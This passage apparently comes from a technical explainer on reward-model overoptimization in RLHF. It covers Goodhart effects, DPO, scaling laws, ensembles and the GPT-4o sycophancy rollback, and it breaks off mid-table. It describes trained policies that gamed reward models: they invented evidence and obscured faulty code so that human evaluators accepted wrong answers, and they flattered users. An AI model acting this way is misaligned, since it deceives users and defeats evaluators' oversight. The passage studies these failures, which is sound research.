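Repeating the process therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward and leaves the α term unchanged. The formula cannot hold for every k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit as the rounds got shorter. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance.

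Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, although some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, which casts doubt on the assumption that a run can be divided into equal steps with the same coefficients.

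### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, the answers with the highest proxy rewards will tend to be those with lucky errors. When both parts are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer is

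average gold reward + (proxy reward − average proxy reward) × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V is the variance. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, an answer whose proxy reward is 2 above average has a gold reward only 1.6 above average. The gain is smaller than promised, but it never turns into a loss, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the curves fall. Gao and colleagues link it to α. They read the difference between the proxy reward's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

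*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the decline and mostly responsible for β. On this reading, β is smaller for larger reward models because they extrapolate better.

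*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words does not make an answer informative. On the curves, this would look much like noise. The jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied may be another example.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

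These links between causes and coefficients are an interpretation. The experiment did not vary noise and distance from the training data separately, so we can't tell from the fitted curves alone which one caused the decline.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization (DPO) and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained policies of three sizes on the Reddit summary comparisons, at seven strengths of KL constraint. They had no reward model to serve as the proxy, and their gold reward was the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

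The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports the claim that win rates rise and then fall with distance, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is better.

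Overoptimization could begin very early. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs of the largest policy reached their best win rate in the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then declined. This affected IPO less than DPO or SLiC.

The 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy was more resistant. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more resistant. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

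Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine how the model should distribute probability. Suppose answer A beats answer B in one comparison and loses to it in another, while a third answer, C, appears in neither. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever A and B have equal probability, whether each has 50% or both have almost none and C has the rest. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences absent from the training data.

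### What the gold reward counts as good

For any answer, the reward model's total error is the sum of model error and rater error:

score − quality = (score − approval) + (approval − quality)

Gao and colleagues compare the proxy's score with the gold model's score, which stands in for the raters' approval. Their experiment has no separate measure of quality, so rater error is zero by construction. The curves show that model error grows, but they cannot show whether rater error does.

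The gold model learned from the InstructGPT contractors' rankings. If those contractors liked a confident tone, the gold model probably gives confident answers higher scores. A policy that becomes more confident would then appear to improve, even if its answers were only more persuasive to the raters and no better.

The proxy's top choice among 30,000 drafts for the same riddle calls a pothole "a structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model, which is the experiment's own measure of quality, scored it 0.55, slightly above the 0.48 it gave the expected answer, "A sponge". The pothole answer is wrong, but it is longer and sounds technical. One question is weak evidence, and raters might have found a two-word answer abrupt.

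Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main limitation of their work. They note that labels can differ from what people intend, for instance when labelers choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Their example, from Christiano and colleagues, is a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The instructions to the raters may have added to the gap. The gold model learned from training labels, for which Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when a user's request made it conflict with other goals. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

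Two cases show what the experiment can and cannot detect. In the first, suppose raters judge quality correctly and all of the error is in the reward model. With the best-of-n coefficients used earlier, approval is 0.75 above its starting level at 1 nat, 1.0 above at 4 nats, 0.75 above at 9 nats, and back at its starting level at 16 nats. Quality follows the same path, so a fall in approval reliably indicates a fall in quality.

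Now suppose the reward model copies the raters perfectly and the raters are wrong. On a set of hard questions, 60% of the base policy's answers are correct but cautious, and 40% are wrong but confident. Raters choose the confident answer in 60% of comparisons between the two kinds. Applying the formula for the best policy from earlier gives:

| Optimization strength | Correct answers | Comparisons won against the base policy |
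|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 16% | 54% |
| 10 | 3% | 56% |

In this example, approval rises at every step while accuracy falls sharply. The proxy and gold rewards would rise together, so a researcher who looked only at them would find no overoptimization. The example is deliberately extreme, because every correct answer is cautious and every wrong one is confident. On most real questions, a policy can be both correct and confident.

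There is also evidence that accuracy can improve. Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where every fact should come from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the models optimized against the reward model were also somewhat more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, although the smallest was slightly worse. However, the InstructGPT models were first trained on human-written answers, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing finished models also cannot show whether accuracy would have started to fall with more optimization.

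A gold reward that measures real success can still hide a specific failure if it is too broad. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot control, reports that task success rose during optimization while one type of failure became more common. The simulator recorded both outcomes independently of the reward, so neither depended on anyone's impression. Checking for a fall in the gold reward would have missed this problem. For language models, this suggests separately measuring accuracy on the questions where raters are easiest to mislead, since average accuracy over all questions may keep improving even if accuracy on those questions falls.

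The gold model is not a perfect copy of the raters either. It and all the proxies started from GPT-3, so the gold model and a proxy may err in the same direction on unusual answers. The gold reward would then stay high after real people had begun to dislike the answers, and the curves, which already omit rater error, would also understate model error. Gao and colleagues mention this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human raters.

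The substitutes in the later experiments have similar limits, because each gold reward measures what a particular judge approves of. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model that its developers had trained on human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, lists and bold text even more than people do.

### More comparisons and a closer copy

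Gao and colleagues never found a clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons, they find that the greatest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL)

The smaller of the two quantities, KL divergence or the number of comparisons, sets the limit. When the KL divergence is small, more data brings little benefit because the policy cannot move far enough to use it. Moving further is useless with few comparisons because the data cannot identify better answers.

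The argument treats optimization as choosing the best item from a list. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of these suit a given prompt, the policy can choose between about 2pM answers about which the data contain any information. The best of m normal draws lies on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Combining this with the limit of σ√(2 · KL) from the previous section gives

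gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound holds however developers use the comparisons, with exact or noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow in step with log(pM). A smaller divergence leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

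Such growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data over that range. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 training prompts and compared them in pairs. They then used each trained proxy to pick the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward of the chosen answers at any n.

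For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the result for √log M. With the larger proxies and exact labels, the square root did fit significantly better. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The results are strong evidence of slow, logarithmic growth, but the square root is less certain.

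The theory also simplifies by treating rewards as independent, so that learning about one answer reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas real reward models generalize. It assumes normally distributed rewards too, but the gold rewards in the experiment were not for any of the four prompts the researchers examined closely. The researchers did not train any policy with reinforcement learning. They either selected from existing answers or reweighted them using the formula for the best policy.

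The 70-billion-parameter gold model appears to be one of the reward models that NVIDIA built from the comparisons described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). If so, its raters worked under better conditions than the InstructGPT contractors. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and code questions to people with software engineering experience. Raters could also search the internet to check claims. These measures should reduce rater error. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. This filtering removes careless ratings but keeps any bias that the raters share, and might even strengthen it by discarding the rating of someone who noticed a mistake.

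The new formula supports an inference that Aouad and colleagues do not draw. More comparisons bring the proxy closer to the raters' judgments, including their biases. Suppose that approval is the sum of quality and rhetoric, which are independent and normally distributed, and that quality accounts for 80% of the variance in approval. By the regression formula above, a gain of 2 standard deviations in approval then consists of 1.6 from quality and 0.4 from rhetoric. If more data raises the gain by 40%, to 2.8, the contribution from rhetoric also rises by 40%, to 0.56. The extra comparisons make the answers both better and more persuasive, and rhetoric still accounts for 20% of the gain.

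Under the advice about KL divergence, a developer with more comparisons can also optimize harder, which is safe in the sense that approval will keep rising for longer. The policy then moves further toward every feature that raters like, whether or not that feature improves answers. When quality and rhetoric conflict, as in the table of cautious and confident answers, a better reward model lets the policy go further in the wrong direction before the gold reward falls.

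Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work. A test of the inference would need both. Researchers would train reward models on increasing numbers of human comparisons, optimize a policy against each reward model, check the answers against known facts, and ask people which answers they prefer.

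## Whether people are more persuaded by the optimized text

A gold reward is a proxy for people's approval, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether people are accepting more false answers. To find out, they need to measure how often people accept the policy's answers and how often those answers are right, both before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured both for questions about long texts and for computer programs.

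### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). For each question, the policy chose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, then argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage that long, so evaluators had to search it or trust the argument. In the programming test, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

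Wen and colleagues used 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python well as evaluators, after dropping candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained question-answering policies against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For programming, they used the rule described earlier, which accepts any program that passes the two easiest tests.

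| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were judging wrong outputs for the same questions both times. The paper's headline figures, 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, are the percentage-point increases in this row.

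Training might have made all outputs more convincing, right or wrong. We can check this from the first two rows. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, T the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept, and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

approval = cT + (1 − c)F

error rate = c(1 − T) + (1 − c)F

Subtracting the error rate from the approval rate leaves c(2T − 1). If c stays the same, the change in T is the change in approval minus the change in the error rate, all divided by 2c. With about half of the answers correct, T fell by about 10 points under the task-specific reward and rose by about 2 under the general one. For programming, T hardly changed, whatever the value of c.

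Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs. Training seems to have removed the signs that evaluators had used to recognize wrong answers. If it had only given every answer a more persuasive tone, evaluators should have accepted more of the correct ones too.

The examples fit this reading. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending choice A and end by defending choice B. After training, these arguments were more consistent, and the policy supported them with convincing invented evidence or selective quotations from the passage. Faulty programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first and were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained policy's program for the same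 problem passed 58.3%.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Each percentage in the last row seems to be based on about 100 questions. If each question was judged once, the 95% margin of error on each increase would be about 13 percentage points either way. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results. But the programming result came from only 10 programmers and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

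As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with a reward for correctness, meaning choosing the right answer or passing all of the benchmark's tests. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than before. Reinforcement learning evidently does not make wrong outputs this convincing regardless of the reward. But the correctness reward for question answering did not depend on the policy's arguments, which stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. The control therefore compares rewarding convincing arguments with not rewarding arguments, and does not show what would happen with a reward model that scored both the answer and the argument accurately.

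Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on this policy. We would expect this if the policy had become misleading without representing any plan to mislead, but also if the detector transfers badly between models.

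### Faults in the training set-up

Researchers who had wanted to build on the experiment found problems in its code and wrote the ICLR blog post that disputes this evidence. In the question-answering runs, neither reward model received the passage that the arguments were about. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

When a reward model can do little better than guess which answer is right, only other features, such as how convincing the argument sounds, can raise the score it gives.

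The policy had too little information as well. During training, the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy already chose B 88.5% of the time. A policy that always gives the same letter is right about half the time, so its accuracy had little chance to improve.

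Correctness did rise in the control run, which complicates this explanation. If that policy was also given the shortened passages, they must have contained enough information for some improvement. In that case, the greater obstacle was probably that the reward model's input didn't include the passage.

The critics then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

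This reversal is good evidence that the original training gave the policy unusually little incentive to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about whether people would be misled, because the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. Even if 72% of the policy's answers are correct, training may have made the other 28% more convincing. The critics' new prompts also marked which of the policy's quotations matched the passage word for word. This directly discourages invented evidence, which was one of the main ways the original policy misled people. Many preference-training pipelines have no such check.

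The critics also define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and they report that it had disappeared even in the run with shortened passages. That definition excludes runs in which reward rises and accuracy stays flat, yet Wen and colleagues reported rising approval with flat accuracy.

Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward models are an intrinsic part of the design. They say they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They also note that they never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

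The last point is fair. The explanation for the missing passage is less convincing, because a hurried reader can still search a text for a name or a quotation, as the study's own evaluators could. The published paper presents the experiment as a standard RLHF pipeline, while the reply calls it a "model organism", a system that researchers build with known flaws to study them. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's, so few readers would have noticed the problem.

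Nobody has shown that the evaluators' judgments were recorded or analysed wrongly, so the human measurements still stand. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers even though they had the passage that the reward model lacked. Training against a reward model that lacks relevant information can therefore produce a policy that misleads people who have it. This supports the possibility that amplified persuasive features will work on readers. However, the question-answering results no longer support the claim that this happens under ordinary training, where the reward model is usually given whatever the raters saw.

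The programming result is more reliable because the reward came from running the programs, so it contained some information about correctness. The training code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain a programming policy to find out. The remaining weakness is that the researchers designed the reward by hand to resemble what evaluators check.

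*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the rate before training. In a marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) became more common. The paper measures satisfaction separately from honesty, but it counts kinds of misleading language and does not test whether anyone came to believe something false. Unless people gave the satisfaction ratings, the increase shows only that training achieved its objective.

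### A reward model for changing minds

Part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward model that predicts persuasion itself. In the full study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The model's persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between people who read its arguments and a control group.

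The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n with a reward model trained on measured opinion change instead of rater approval. By the formula given earlier, choosing from 12 drafts moves each reply at most about 1.6 nats from the base policy, which is light optimization.

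Participants reported their opinions only before and after the whole conversation, so a reply could be credited for helping a later argument persuade them. Reward models that score single answers cannot credit a reply in this way.

The selection step alone added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The gain from selection came from choosing among responses the model had already written, with its weights fixed, whereas Wen and colleagues found more persuasive wrong answers after changing a policy's weights.

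Selection helped much less with models that their developers had already trained heavily. Averaged over two of the studies, it added 0.63 points, and in one of them it added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may differ less from each other, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This fits Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule, under which a feature cannot become more common if the drafts do not vary in it. However, the researchers in these studies selected only among replies written under the same instructions, and selecting across different instructions might have produced a larger gain.

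They measured accuracy separately. GPT-4o extracted the checkable claims from each conversation, and a version of the model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
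| Selecting replies with the reward model (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The most persuasive conversations tended to contain more facts, or apparent facts. Of eight instructions about how to argue, the most persuasive was to concentrate on information and evidence, but it also made models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction and 78% with the others.

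False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study's conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models pushed to produce many facts apparently produce more false ones too, and rewarding them for changing minds does nothing to prevent this.

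The number of claims may explain only a small part of what the reward model selected for. Using it with the open models added 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. If the same relationship holds for selected replies, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, or 15%. The reward model probably also selected for relevant claims or other qualities that made a reply convincing.

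The argument about ordinary preference training depends on persuasiveness being predictable enough to optimize, and this experiment shows that it is. A reward model can learn what changes people's minds, what it learns applies to new people, and modest selection using its scores has a measurable effect.

In ordinary preference training, the labels instead record which answer raters think is better, which may not be the answer that would change their minds. People may enjoy a reply that agrees with them without changing their opinion, or be persuaded by an argument they dislike. Hackenburg and colleagues also told every model to persuade, while an assistant usually answers a question without trying to persuade anyone.

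How much selecting for approval increases persuasion then depends on how closely the two are correlated. If an ordinary reward model's scores and the opinion changes that replies produce are jointly normal, selecting on those scores makes replies more persuasive in proportion to the correlation between them. If this correlation were half as strong as the one between the persuasion model's predictions and actual opinion changes, selecting from the same number of drafts would add about 1.2 points instead of 2.3. A correlation of zero would produce no gain, and a negative one would make replies less persuasive. The correlation cannot be estimated from the experiment, because it had no condition in which an ordinary reward model chose the replies.

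The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are a closer match to ordinary training. They are probably about the same size and differ mainly in what OpenAI did after the initial training. In a direct comparison, the later version was clearly more persuasive and much less accurate. Developers train such models partly on preferences, so both effects are what we would expect if the argument is right. But OpenAI has not published what it changed, and the later version may simply be better at following instructions, including those to be persuasive and give plenty of facts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given the information instruction, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

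### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A month after that March version, OpenAI released the sycophantic update described at the start. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of the episode, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback in training, without enough attention to how people's use of the model develops over time.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting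 sycophancy.

Adding a new signal can make optimization favor agreement over correction. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.3 lower than corrections, while the new signal, user ratings, scores them 0.5 higher. If developers average the two equally, agreeing answers score 0.1 higher. At an optimization strength of 10, the main signal alone would cut the odds of agreement by a factor of 20, while the average would raise them by a factor of 2.7. User ratings could still help catch bad answers, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

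OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trial with users both looked good before the release. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the company's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, its staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

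The withdrawn model flattered people, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users' approval of it points to rater error, but the episode is not a controlled test of the user-feedback signal. The trial compared the old model with a new one that differed in several ways. Isolating the signal would have required a second new model, trained identically but without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Its accounts don't report how much users preferred the update or how much more often it agreed with them. They also don't report whether users believed more false things, so the episode is evidence about approval and sycophancy, and only indirectly about persuasion.

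A preference recorded in a trial like this may also be less settled than it looks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between pieces of text, then secretly presented the option they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, though some may have missed them because they cared little about the difference. Either way, a narrow majority in a side-by-side trial is weak evidence that users would still prefer the winning model's answers after thinking about them.

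Wu then corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed, even when a sixth to a third of the labels were wrong and the reward signal had lost half its strength. With half of the labels corrupted, best-of-n selection did no better than choosing answers at random, but the selected answers' scores still rose with n. The study did not measure how often people accepted true and false answers before and after training, so it is not a sounder replication of the comparison by Wen and colleagues. But it shows that a developer who tracked only the reward model's accuracy and scores could mistake a useless reward model for a working one.

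## Why averaging several reward models removes some errors and keeps others

Instead of relying on one reward model, a developer can train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, a policy gains less by exploiting any one of them. But a *shared error*, which all the models make on the same answers, remains in the combined score. When all the models learn from the same raters, the raters' own weaknesses become shared errors.

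### Three ways to combine scores

The members usually train on the same comparisons. They may differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data, or they may start from different language models. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_J of J members:

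- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which trusts the most pessimistic member
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalizes disagreement

Here are three made-up answers scored by five members, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | True worth | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member is fooled | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 3.0 | 1.44 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
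| Nobody is fooled | 1.3 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| All are fooled | 1.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Averaging the scores ranks the answer that one reward model overrated above the better answer that no model overrated. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, corrects this mistake. All three methods give their highest score to the answer that every model overrated.

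Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so one member might score every answer 5 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then always be that member's score, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero. The mean does not have this problem, because a constant offset in any member shifts every answer's mean equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

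### Two experiments with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, following the design of Gao and colleagues. Their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies, which were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate how often people disagree.

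Their main results concern proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. When they used an ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 drafts (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats), the final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. They found no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized disagreement among its models, but using the mean score did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

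Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its models reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without visibly lowering the gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited the gold reward considerably. Ensembles kept their advantage when 35% of labels were reversed and when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

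During training with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to roughly 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers that some members scored too highly and others did not. Answers that all members score too highly incur no such penalty, so the policy can still use them to get a high score.

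Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They could form an ensemble of five from models with different pretraining, or from models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

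The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. On summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% if it was the same. The comparisons did not determine how a reward model should score the unusual answers that optimization finds.

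Averaging helped most where the reward models disagreed most. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary, the best of 64, higher than one from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

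Different pretraining cut the losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. Taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement did no better than taking the mean here.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning still overoptimized an ensemble of the smallest reward models. With the weakest KL penalty, summaries from a policy trained on the mean of five differently pretrained models scored −0.82 according to the larger model, compared with −0.34 under a somewhat stronger penalty. Training on a single small model gave a much lower score of −1.78. With the middle-sized reward models, training on the differently pretrained ensemble kept raising scores where training on single models had begun to lower them.

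The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it may have made the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the results with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. This evaluation showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

In both experiments, ensembles did better than single models, and reinforcement learning was harder to control than best-of-n. The results differ mainly in the errors that remained after averaging. One reason is that randomly reversed labels favour no particular style. A network can fit this noise in many ways, depending partly on its seed, so averaging several networks removes part of the resulting error. Human labels also contain consistent preferences, which push every model in the ensemble in the same direction.

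The researchers also looked for different things. Coste and colleagues judged success by the gold reward, so anything the gold model scored higher counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the optimized text with the human data and found that averaging had not prevented the growth in lists, length and copying described earlier.

The strong results for the minimum and the penalty may be partly due to small, noisily trained proxies, whose scores vary a lot between seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found these rules slightly better only with their smaller reward models on summaries, and they suggest the same explanation.

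One set of samples from the synthetic experiment hints at what a gold reward can overlook. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with reinforcement learning against a single reward model repeated itself at length. With ensembles that used the minimum reward or a disagreement penalty, four answers correctly named Seattle-Tacoma but put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. These distances cannot all be right, yet each looks as if someone had checked it. The base policy may invent distances just as often, so the samples show only that the ensembles did not remove this kind of false precision.

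A later comparison adds little evidence about human preferences. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested ensembles of four reward models with different seeds on human comparisons of helpfulness. The ensembles predicted about 55% of choices, compared with 44.6% for a single model. The single model did worse than guessing, and averaging similar models would not normally raise such a result above 50%, so something other than averaging probably contributed.

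### How much error survives averaging

The arithmetic is old and comes from survey sampling. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August, apply it to reward models. Suppose each of J members scores an answer as its quality plus an error. Let every error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

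variance = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/J. With five models and ρ = 0.6, it falls only to 0.68σ², the same reduction as averaging about 1.5 independent models (1/0.68).

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
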